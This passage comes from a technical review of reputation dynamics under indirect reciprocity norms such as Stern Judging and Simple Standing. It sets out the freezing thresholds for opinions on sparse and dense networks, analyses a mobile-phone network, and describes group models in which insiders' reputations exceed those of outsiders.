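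Setting λ to 1 gives a rough estimate of the active range for other population sizes. It begins at about 10 acquaintances per person in a population of 100, 32 in a population of 1,000 and 1,000 in a population of a million. It ends where the average person is a stranger to only about one other, whatever the population size. For a given N, λ is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4N/27. It therefore can't exceed 1 in groups of six or fewer, which suggests that very small groups freeze even when some links are missing.

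### Sparse networks freeze one pair at a time

In a network without triangles, only the two people playing a game see it. Suppose everyone thinks well of themselves. When two acquaintances first play each other, the donor acts on their opinion of the recipient, and the recipient then forms the same opinion of the donor. From then on the two opinions match and never change.

With 100 people and 50 links, all opinions freeze by the time every pair of acquaintances has played. This takes 225 games on average, or a little over two turns as donor per person.

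Such a network freezes quickly, but its final state depends heavily on the initial opinions. Each pair settles on the initial opinion of whoever was the donor first, so the average share of good opinions stays at its initial value, q. A population with q = 0.8 ends with 80% good opinions and one with q = 0.2 ends with 20%, whereas on a complete graph both would end with 68%. Without triangles, any pattern of mutual likes and dislikes is frozen (a network with 50 links has 2⁵⁰ of them), so the population needn't split into two groups.

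### Equations for pairs, triangles and groups of four

To explain the thresholds, Oishi and colleagues follow three averages over the whole network. All three equal 1 in a frozen state and are close to 0 if opinions are random.

- Edge balance, Θ, is the average of σ_ij · σ_ji over all pairs of acquaintances. It is 1 if every like or dislike is mutual.
- Triad balance, Φ, is the average product for triangles, so the imbalance is 1 − Φ.
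- Tetrad balance, Ψ, is the average of σ_ik · σ_jk · σ_il · σ_jl over groups of four who all know one another. It is 1 if any two people who agree about one person also agree about every other, and any two who disagree about one disagree about every other. On a complete graph, it corresponds to the correlation ρ from the model with frequent errors.

When donor d plays recipient r and o watches, d and r have the same opinion of each other afterwards. The new product for the pair d and o is σ_do · σ_or · σ_dr, so d and o have matching opinions only if this triangle product was +1 before the game. Of the six products for the triangle of d, r and o, two become +1, one takes the value of σ_ro · σ_or, and the other three don't change on average.

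Now let n be a non-observing neighbour, who knows d and o but not r. If o's opinion of d changes, three of the six products for the triangle of d, o and n change sign, because n's opinions stay the same. Otherwise, none of the six products change.

Oishi and colleagues then replace each product by its average, which gives a mean-field approximation. Let T be the average number of observers besides the donor and the recipient, and Q the average number of pairs of such observers who know each other. Let S be the average number of groups of four that contain the donor, at least one of these observers and at least one non-observing neighbour. The changes per game are proportional to

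Θ: (1 − Θ) + T(Φ − Θ),

Φ: T[2(1 − Φ) + (Θ − Φ)] + 2Q(Ψ − Φ) − 3λTΦ(1 − Φ),

Ψ: Q[(1 − Ψ) + 2(Φ − Ψ)] − 2SΨ(1 − Φ).

(These coefficients follow from the update rules in the paper's appendices. Some of the coefficients in its printed equations differ.)

The last terms in the equations for Φ and Ψ come from non-observing neighbours. As long as the averages are positive, these terms push the population away from balance, and all the other terms either pull it towards balance or bring the three averages closer together. The last terms contain the factor 1 − Φ, so they vanish when every triangle is balanced. A frozen population therefore stays frozen at any density, but the density determines whether a small amount of imbalance dies out or grows.

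In sparse networks, groups of four who all know one another are rare, so the term with Q is negligible. A small imbalance then dies out if

λ < (3 + 2T)/(3 + 3T).

The right-hand side lies between 2/3 and 1, which is the range the paper gives. In a sparse random network, T is almost equal to λ, and the condition becomes λ < 0.85. This corresponds to p below about 0.92/√N. (An appendix to the paper instead puts the limit at Np² = √2, using equations with different coefficients.)

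For a fixed p between 0 and 1, all three averages approach zero as N grows, so opinions in large populations of this kind look random by any of these measures.

### Networks with only a few links missing

Suppose each person is a stranger to c others on average, so that 1 − p = c/N. In this case λ is close to c. Almost everyone observes every game, and Θ and Φ soon become nearly equal to Ψ. The remaining slow change follows

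dΨ/dt = (2/N²)(1 − Ψ)(1 − 2cΨ),

with time measured in games. If c is below 1/2, Ψ rises to 1 and opinions freeze. If c is above 1/2, Ψ settles at 1/(2c) and opinions keep changing.

Oishi and colleagues give the equilibrium as 1/(1 + c) instead. That value is below 1 for every positive c, so opinions would stay active however few links were missing. This prediction conflicts with their own stability condition for dense networks, λ < 1/2, and with their simulations, in which sufficiently dense networks froze. The formula 1/(2c) agrees with the condition and the simulations, and it follows from their main equation for Ψ if one corrects a misprinted coefficient. Both formulas approach zero as more links go missing.

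When c is 0, the equation gives the same speed as copying on a complete graph, where two columns take about N²/2 games on average to descend from a single column. Balance takes longer and longer to return as c approaches 1/2. At c = 0.25, it takes twice as long as in a population with no missing links.

At c = 1/2, N/4 links are missing, which is 25 of the 4,950 possible links among 100 people, or 250 of the 499,500 among 1,000. The exact threshold is uncertain because the equations ignore chance differences between runs, which are large when opinions change this slowly, but simulations confirm its rough scale. Two permanent groups therefore form only if the graph is complete or nearly so, which is unlikely in a large population. Oishi and colleagues suggest that the upper threshold might matter in organizations and in the network of relations between countries.

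### The active state from different starts

In the middle range of p, a population has both frozen states it could reach and an active state in which it keeps changing. To test whether the active state depends on the initial opinions, Oishi and colleagues also started some populations close to a frozen state. They divided people into two equal groups regardless of who knew whom, set 99% of opinions to fit the division, and drew the rest at random.

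Some of these runs froze. In the others, imbalance rose to about the level in populations that started from random opinions, which seldom froze. The missing links therefore keep most populations from freezing, and those that don't freeze seem to approach the same long-run statistics. Reputations converge in this sense, although no individual opinion settles.

Such a state is called quasi-stationary because its statistics are stable only until the population freezes. In the active range, the average time until it freezes grows exponentially with N, as does the time until a switch between levels in the three-player games.

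We can't tell from the share of good opinions whether a population has frozen. As on a complete graph, reversing all relations between one person and everybody else leaves the rules unchanged. So if each initial opinion is good with probability 1/2, every opinion of another person remains good with probability 1/2 after any number of games, at any density. The share is also 1/2 in the infinite-population model under private Stern Judging.

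Individual opinions change often in the active state. If p is 0.5 and N is large, an acquaintance sees about half of a donor's games and reverses their opinion of the donor after about half of those, or roughly one game in four. Two people agree about a third person only about half the time, so unconditional defectors earn the most, as they do at the infinite-population equilibrium.

Both kinds of start had about as many good opinions as bad ones, so the comparison doesn't test whether a population that starts with 80% good opinions reaches the same state. If its long-run state doesn't depend on its start, the symmetry implies that its share of good opinions must also fall to 1/2. A population in which everyone starts with a good opinion of everyone is an exception, because it is already frozen.

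### Errors on trees of triangles and lattices

When assessment errors are rare, opinions on a complete graph stay close to a frozen pattern. Bae and colleagues argue that opinions in sparse networks would not, based on evidence from the older model of balance in which each relation follows the majority of the two people's common acquaintances.

If two people have only one common acquaintance, there is no majority to consult, and this model follows the same rule as Stern Judging. The rules also match with two common acquaintances, provided that a coin toss decides the sign when the two suggest different ones.

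Physicists have solved the older model exactly on two networks in which each link belongs to two triangles. One is a tree of triangles, in which neighbouring triangles share a link but never form a closed ring. The other is the triangular lattice, which covers a plane with triangles. At any noise level above zero, friendly and hostile relations are equally common on both networks, and the population never settles into a lasting overall pattern. Bae and colleagues call this state disordered.

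Most triangles can still be balanced despite this disorder. If T now stands for the noise level, the average product for a triangle in the older model is tanh(1/T). At T = 0.5, when two common acquaintances suggest the same sign for a relation, it takes the opposite sign in only about one in 3,000 updates. About 98% of triangles are then balanced, even though half of all relations are hostile. The exact solutions therefore show that no particular division of the population lasts, but they do not show that most triangles are unbalanced.

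Malarz and Wołoszyn (2020), in *Expulsion from structurally balanced paradise*, found much stronger disorder when they simulated the older model on triangular lattices of up to 10,000 people. Every relation was friendly at first. At T = 0.5, half of the relations ended up hostile and half of the triangles unbalanced, exactly as expected if each relation were equally likely to be friendly or hostile, independently of the others. The time this took didn't depend on population size, except in small populations with little noise.

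At T = 0.1, mistakes were so rare that no relation changed in 100 million steps. But when 5% of relations started out hostile, the population became as disordered as at higher noise levels.

All relations in these simulations changed simultaneously, which probably explains why so many triangles were unbalanced. Malarz and Wołoszyn note that the lattice doesn't reach full balance under simultaneous changes, even without noise. If relations changed one at a time, the exact solution would apply and nearly all triangles would be balanced at low noise. Games under Stern Judging also happen one at a time, so the simulations are weak evidence about reputations.

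The balance equations apply more directly to Stern Judging. On both of these networks, two people besides the donor and the recipient observe each game, and each triangle has one non-observing neighbour for any choice of donor and recipient. Under the sparse-network condition, opinions can freeze only if λ is below 7/9. Here λ is 1, so opinions should remain active even without errors, but this value is too close to the threshold for a rough approximation to be reliable.

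### Other norms and a telephone network

In *Frustrated opinion dynamics on real networks and its predictors*, Kuroda, Kaski and Shimada (2023) extended the error-free model to all the leading eight norms. They simulated random networks of 50 people, varying p from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Only L2, L5 and Stern Judging produced an active state. At p = 0.5, imbalance stayed high under these three norms and fell to zero under the other five.

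The explanation may lie in how each norm judges donors who meet a bad recipient. Under L1, Simple Standing, L4 and Staying, a good donor keeps their good reputation however they treat a bad recipient. Under Judging, a good donor can lose their good reputation by helping a bad recipient, but a bad donor can't regain one however they treat a bad recipient. Only L2, L5 and Stern Judging allow donors both to lose and to regain a good reputation in games with bad recipients, so the same opinion can switch back and forth.

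Kuroda and colleagues then used a real network from mobile-phone records, with 351,299 people and 434,083 links, each between two people who had called each other. They divided it into clusters of triangles connected by shared links, because opinions in one cluster don't affect those in another. They ran Stern Judging 100 times on each of four clusters and found that opinions didn't freeze in any of them.

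A random network with the same number of people and links as any of these clusters should freeze, according to the λ test.

| Cluster | People | Links | λ in a random network of the same density | Triangles per link in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,641 | 15,906 | 0.006 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2,571 | 11,253 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 307 | 773 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 156 | 537 | 0.29 | 3.3 |

The test fails because two people who share an acquaintance are much more likely to know each other in this network than in a random one. Each link in cluster 1 belongs to about two triangles on average, while in a random network of the same density fewer than one link in 100 would belong to any. Oishi and colleagues point out that people in large social networks usually have few acquaintances relative to population size, which would place these networks below the lower threshold, where opinions are expected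 to freeze. The phone data show that such networks can still contain active clusters.

Counting triangles gives a better prediction, though not an exact one. Kuroda and colleagues compared each cluster with random networks that had as many triangles on average, and with others that had as many groups of four people who all know one another. Each cluster's imbalance lay between those of the two kinds of network.

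Within a cluster, some opinions change much more often than others. Triangles that were only a few steps from many other triangles tended to be the least balanced. The rank correlation between a triangle's closeness to others and its average imbalance was 0.59 in cluster 1 and between 0.81 and 0.93 in the other three. Counting only the triangles within three to six steps predicted imbalance best, and those further away added little information.

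Most of the phone network lies outside these active regions. Its 47,646 triangles can contain at most 142,938 different links, so at least two thirds of the network's links belong to no triangle. Opinions along those links freeze almost as soon as the two people have played. Most relations in a population can therefore settle early and permanently while opinions in its densely connected parts never do. Kuroda and colleagues expect unconditional defectors to spread more easily in those parts, because under certain payoffs people in less balanced regions earn less on average.

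## Regular networks, clustered networks and groups

Most research on reputation in regular and clustered networks is about whether cooperation spreads. Players usually change their strategies during the simulations, so a steady level of cooperation may only show that one strategy has displaced the others. There is less evidence about reputations alone, and the clearest comes from models of groups.

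### Rings with few or many neighbours

*The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017) places 400 people on a ring, each linked to the same number of nearest neighbours. This number ranges from two to the whole population. People are unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors or Discriminators, and strategies evolve. The simulations compare Scoring, Shunning, Stern Judging and Simple Standing under both public and private assessment.

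The success of cooperation depended on the ratio of benefit to cost, the number of neighbours, and how people observed and made errors. Simple Standing, the most tolerant of the four norms, supported cooperation under the widest range of conditions.

With private assessment, the share of good opinions settled near 100% under Simple Standing, near 0% under Shunning and near 50% under Stern Judging, where people formed two equal camps. The infinite-population model gives the same order for the three norms. The camps under Stern Judging resemble those on a complete graph with rare errors. The study leaves open what happens to private opinions when each person has only a few neighbours.

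The error-free model of Oishi and colleagues suggests an answer for Stern Judging. If everyone on a ring has two neighbours, there are no triangles, so opinions freeze one pair at a time, as in sparse random networks. If everyone has four neighbours, the average number of non-observing neighbours per triangle is two thirds. This is below the limit of 0.8 that their balance equations give for this ring, so opinions should freeze here too, although the approximation is rough.

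### Reputations learned from a neighbour

*Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (Podder, Righi and Takács, 2021) uses a network only to pass on information. Any two people in the population can meet, and each then decides whether to help the other. Before playing, each asks a randomly chosen neighbour of the other about that person's reputation. Neighbours witness each of a person's games with probability δ and otherwise keep their old opinion.

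In the main simulations, 300 people, each with about 11 neighbours, follow one of the leading eight norms, and an unconditional defector appears about once every ten rounds. Strategies evolve as people either copy their most successful neighbour or switch to whichever strategy earns most in the whole population.

When neighbours witnessed every game and made no mistakes, all eight norms kept cooperation high. This was also true on regular networks, scale-free networks (where a few people have very many links) and small-world networks (rings with some links moved at random). In the supplement, Podder and colleagues report more than 98% cooperation on all the small-world networks they tried. On regular networks, cooperation was slightly lower when each person had only two neighbours.

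Cooperation almost disappeared when neighbours witnessed only 10% of games. Four of the norms (L3 to L6) did well only when δ was above 0.4, while the other four did well at 0.3. Under L3 to L6, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person becomes good, so two defectors who meet can both regain good reputations.

Podder and colleagues measured cooperation, not reputations, and ended a run when the shares of the strategies had stopped changing. They also didn't let reputations settle before people revised their strategies. A round has 100 games on average, or two thirds of a game per person, and each person reconsiders their strategy about once every ten rounds, so people play about seven games between revisions. If δ is 10%, a neighbour updates their opinion of someone only once in every ten games that person plays, so strategies change faster than opinions. This may be one reason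 why cooperation fails at low δ.

Larger populations cooperated less when people compared strategies across the whole population. But the total number of games per round was the same for all population sizes, so people in larger populations played fewer games between revisions. The decline is therefore not evidence that reputations converge less well in large networks.

### Clustering can slow strategies and speed up news

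A network is highly clustered if two acquaintances of the same person usually know each other. In *Evolutionary Reputation Games On Social Networks*, Avin and Dayan-Rosenman varied clustering in networks where any two people are only a few links apart. More clustering increased cooperation, but the population took longer to reach the cooperative equilibrium. It could get there sooner if people remembered more or kept track of more people.

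Strategies evolve in this model too, so the delay may come from strategies spreading slowly, reputations settling slowly, or both. Local contact doesn't always cause a delay. In simulations by Podder and colleagues, cooperation levelled off after 500 to 3,000 rounds when people copied their neighbours, compared with about 20,000 rounds when they compared strategies across the whole population.

In *Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed*, David-Barrett (2022) avoids this ambiguity by keeping strategies fixed. He simulated all 59 connected networks in which ten people have four acquaintances each. One person is a cheater who never helps. The other nine help anyone they don't think is a cheater, and before each game they also consider what their trusted acquaintances think. Someone who has seen a person cheat never trusts that person again.

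In these networks, clustering (the share of possible triangles that exist) ranged from 0% to 70%. The higher the clustering, the fewer games it took before cooperators earned more than the cheater. Above about 30%, it took less than one game per person, because acquaintances could warn one another before they had all met the cheater.

On all 59 networks, everyone who plays the cheater ends up distrusting them, so clustering changes how fast the cheater's reputation falls but not its final level. This outcome is easy to reach because trust can only be lost under this norm. Under Stern Judging, the same triangles can keep opinions changing indefinitely, as in the phone network.

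### Recent simulations on lattices and changing networks

*Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025) is one of the few network studies that report how reputations are distributed. In the study, people accumulate reputation points while strategies evolve. After 2,000 steps, scores on a square lattice averaged 275, with a standard deviation of 71 and a distribution close to a bell curve. Scores on a small-world network averaged 85, with a standard deviation of 173 and a skewed distribution.

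The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network, because the two simulations also used different benefits of cooperation. Points also accumulate over time, so a snapshot after 2,000 steps can't show that the scores have reached their final level.

Average reputation did level off in *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (2025), another spatial model in which strategies evolve. Clusters of cooperators grew and merged, and after 500 steps both cooperation and average reputation were high and steady. High reputation and cooperation reinforce each other in this model, so the steady reputation level can't be separated from the success of cooperators.

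*Gossip Agents* (2026) studies learning agents on a network that changes over time. The agents form private opinions from what they observe nearby and average them with their neighbours' opinions. In a prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, however far opinions travelled, while agents without reputations learned to defect. In Harvest, a game about a shared resource, results varied a lot between runs when agents didn't broadcast opinions. The agents may have learned different strategies in different runs, so this variation doesn't show that the same strategies can lead to different reputations.

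### Why insiders look better than outsiders

Group models can keep strategies fixed and follow reputations alone. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, divide an infinite population of Discriminators into M equal groups. A donor meets a member of their own group with probability θ. Each group has one observer, who judges every donor in the population and shares the verdicts only with that group. Observers in different groups err independently, with probability e, and help never fails. (*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) also gives each group an observer of its own.)

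The equilibrium shares of people in good standing are as follows.

| Norm | In the eyes of their own group | In the eyes of another group |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 1 − e | about 1 − e(1 + θ)/θ |
| Stern Judging | 1 − e | 1/2 |
| Scoring | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If e is 1% and half of all games are within groups, 99% of people have a good reputation in their own group under Simple Standing, and 97% have one in another group. Under Stern Judging, the shares are 99% and 50%.

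Everyone uses the same norm for insiders and outsiders, and donors ignore group membership. Insiders still look better, because donors share their own group's opinion of every recipient. A donor helps recipients the group regards as good and refuses those it regards as bad, so the group approves either way unless its observer makes a mistake.

If another group likes a recipient whom the donor's group dislikes, the donor's refusal to help looks unjustified to that group. Under Stern Judging, the donor also loses standing with the other group by helping somebody it dislikes. Under Simple Standing, such help does not lower the donor's standing, so the gap between insiders and outsiders is much smaller.

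To derive the result for Simple Standing, let x be the share of people whom another group considers bad. A donor can become bad in that group's eyes in three ways:

- The group's observer makes a mistake, with probability e.
- The donor refuses a member of their own group whom this group wrongly considers bad. This has a probability of about θe.
- The donor refuses somebody from elsewhere, which has a probability of about (1 − θ)x.

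Adding these up gives x = e + θe + (1 − θ)x, and so x = e(1 + θ)/θ.

When errors are rare, the formula is accurate for two groups but gives too high a share of bad reputations for many groups. Its derivation treats the opinions of different groups as independent, although all observers judge the same games. If one group considers somebody bad for an unjustified refusal, most other groups do too, so they approve when a later donor refuses to help this person. With ten groups, θ = 0.2 and e = 1%, the formula gives 6% bad reputations, but a calculation that accounts for the shared judgments gives about 2%.

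### How outsiders' reputations settle

For each norm, Nakamura and Masuda found exactly one stable equilibrium. Under Stern Judging, every starting point leads to it. As on a complete graph, errors gradually destroy any initial agreement between observers beyond chance, which shrinks in proportion to

exp(−4e(1 − e)t),

where t is the number of turns each person has had as donor. An observer approves of an outsider when the two groups agree about the recipient, so the outsiders' share of good reputations approaches 1/2.

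This takes longer than with public reputations. If everyone starts out good and e is 1%, outsiders are still in good standing 75% of the time after 17 turns per person. Nakamura and Masuda simulated 1,000 people playing for about 100 turns each, by which time the share should have fallen to 51%. The simulated levels of cooperation and bias towards insiders were close to the predictions.

In a small population with rare errors, groups can form alliances that the average of 1/2 does not show. Without errors, Stern Judging divides the groups into at most two alliances, just as it divides individuals on a complete graph. Suppose there are two groups of ten people, everyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, and e is 0.1%. The correlation ρ between the observers' agreement about one person and their agreement about another is then 0.93. For long periods, each group therefore likes either nearly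 everyone in the other or hardly anyone. The long-run probabilities are still unique, but outsiders' reputations are rarely near 1/2.

Group structure also affects which strategies succeed. Under Stern Judging with very many groups, Discriminators resist defectors only if b/c is greater than 1/θ. Under Simple Standing with two groups, Discriminators resist unconditional cooperators only if b/c is less than 1/(1 − θ), because cooperators never lose good standing with the other group by refusing someone.

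Nakamura and Masuda also let some groups use Stern Judging and others Simple Standing. With 20 groups, θ = 0.6 and b/c = 4, members of groups that use the majority norm can earn more, so a population could settle on either norm. Having two stable outcomes for the choice of norm doesn't imply two stable reputation levels under one norm.

### One equilibrium for two unequal groups

Groups can have unequal reputations even when everyone agrees on each person's reputation. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Martin Smit and Fernando Santos study a majority and a minority, both infinitely large, with public reputations. Both the norm used to judge a game and the players' strategies can depend on whether the players belong to the same group. Their proof that reputations have exactly one stable equilibrium assumes that everyone within a group uses the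 same fixed strategy.

Let p be the majority's share of the population, and let G and H be the shares of good people in the majority and the minority. Write J₁ and J₀ for a majority donor's chance of a good verdict after meeting a good or a bad insider, and K₁ and K₀ for the same chances with an outsider. For the majority, G moves towards

p[J₁G + J₀(1 − G)] + (1 − p)[K₁H + K₀(1 − H)].

The minority has an equation of the same form. Both are linear because each verdict depends on only one reputation, the recipient's. The differences J₁ − J₀ and K₁ − K₀ measure how strongly a recipient's reputation affects the donor's. Smit and Santos show that the equilibrium could fail to be unique and stable only if such differences reached 1. Assessment errors prevent this. (The paper credits failed attempts to help, but an unconditional defector never attempts to help, so the proof needs assessment errors.)

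Suppose two populations have the same strategies and norm but different initial reputations. Let Δ be the larger of the two reputation gaps between them, one for the majority and one for the minority. If the differences above never exceed k in size, a donor's chance of a good verdict differs between the populations by at most kΔ. Since k is less than 1, the gaps shrink to zero, and both populations reach the same levels.

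These levels can be very unequal. Suppose the majority makes up 90% of the population and both error rates are 1%, as in the paper's main example. People help good members of their own group and refuse everyone else. Stern Judging applies within groups, but refusing an outsider is always judged bad. In equilibrium, 88% of the majority and 11% of the minority are in good standing, whatever their initial reputations. The same norm applies to both groups, but members of the minority meet outsiders in 90% of their games and lose their good standing each time they refuse one.

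### Public reputations on any network

The comparison also works for any number of groups, including groups of one person. It therefore covers any fixed network with public reputations, as long as verdicts depend only on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation and errors can overturn any verdict. Each person's chance of being in good standing then converges to a value that doesn't depend on the initial reputations.

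If all players are Discriminators, this value is the same for every player and on every network. When both error rates are 5%, it is 91% under Stern Judging or Simple Standing, as in the well-mixed population. If every player is the donor equally often, the effect of the initial reputations falls below one percentage point within about five turns per player on ring, clustered and random networks alike.

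The argument concerns only long-run average reputations. Under Scoring with rare errors, everyone has the same average, but neighbours will often be good or bad at the same time because donors mostly take on their recipients' reputations. The argument also does not cover Staying, under which observers sometimes make no assessment, or norms that use the donor's previous reputation.

With other strategies, local structure can shift the common level considerably. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) divides a large population into small neighbourhoods. People treat neighbours according to how those neighbours last acted locally, and strangers according to their public reputations. Games with neighbours and games with strangers both affect a person's reputation, which follows the Scoring norm.

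Under one of the strategies they describe, people help strangers who are in good standing and neighbours who helped a neighbour last time, and also help other neighbours 10% of the time. With both error rates at 1%, the model's equations have one equilibrium for any share of local games. If all games are with strangers, 34% of people are in good standing, the usual level under Scoring. If half of all games are local, the share is 88%, because the occasional forgiveness keeps neighbours helping each other, and this help also counts towards their public reputations.

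Kawakatsu and colleagues found that their equations matched simulations of finite populations well. Neighbourhood size affects whether rival strategies can invade, but not these average reputations.

A population whose members learn can end up with different reputations from one run to the next, even if reputations are unique for fixed strategies. Smit and Santos also simulated 45 majority and 5 minority agents who adjusted their behaviour after every game. Under Stern Judging, the agents often became either Discriminators, in which case most agents have good reputations, or paradoxical Discriminators, in which case most have bad ones. When Stern Judging applied within groups and Simple Standing between them, three patterns of behaviour appeared about equally often across 50 runs.
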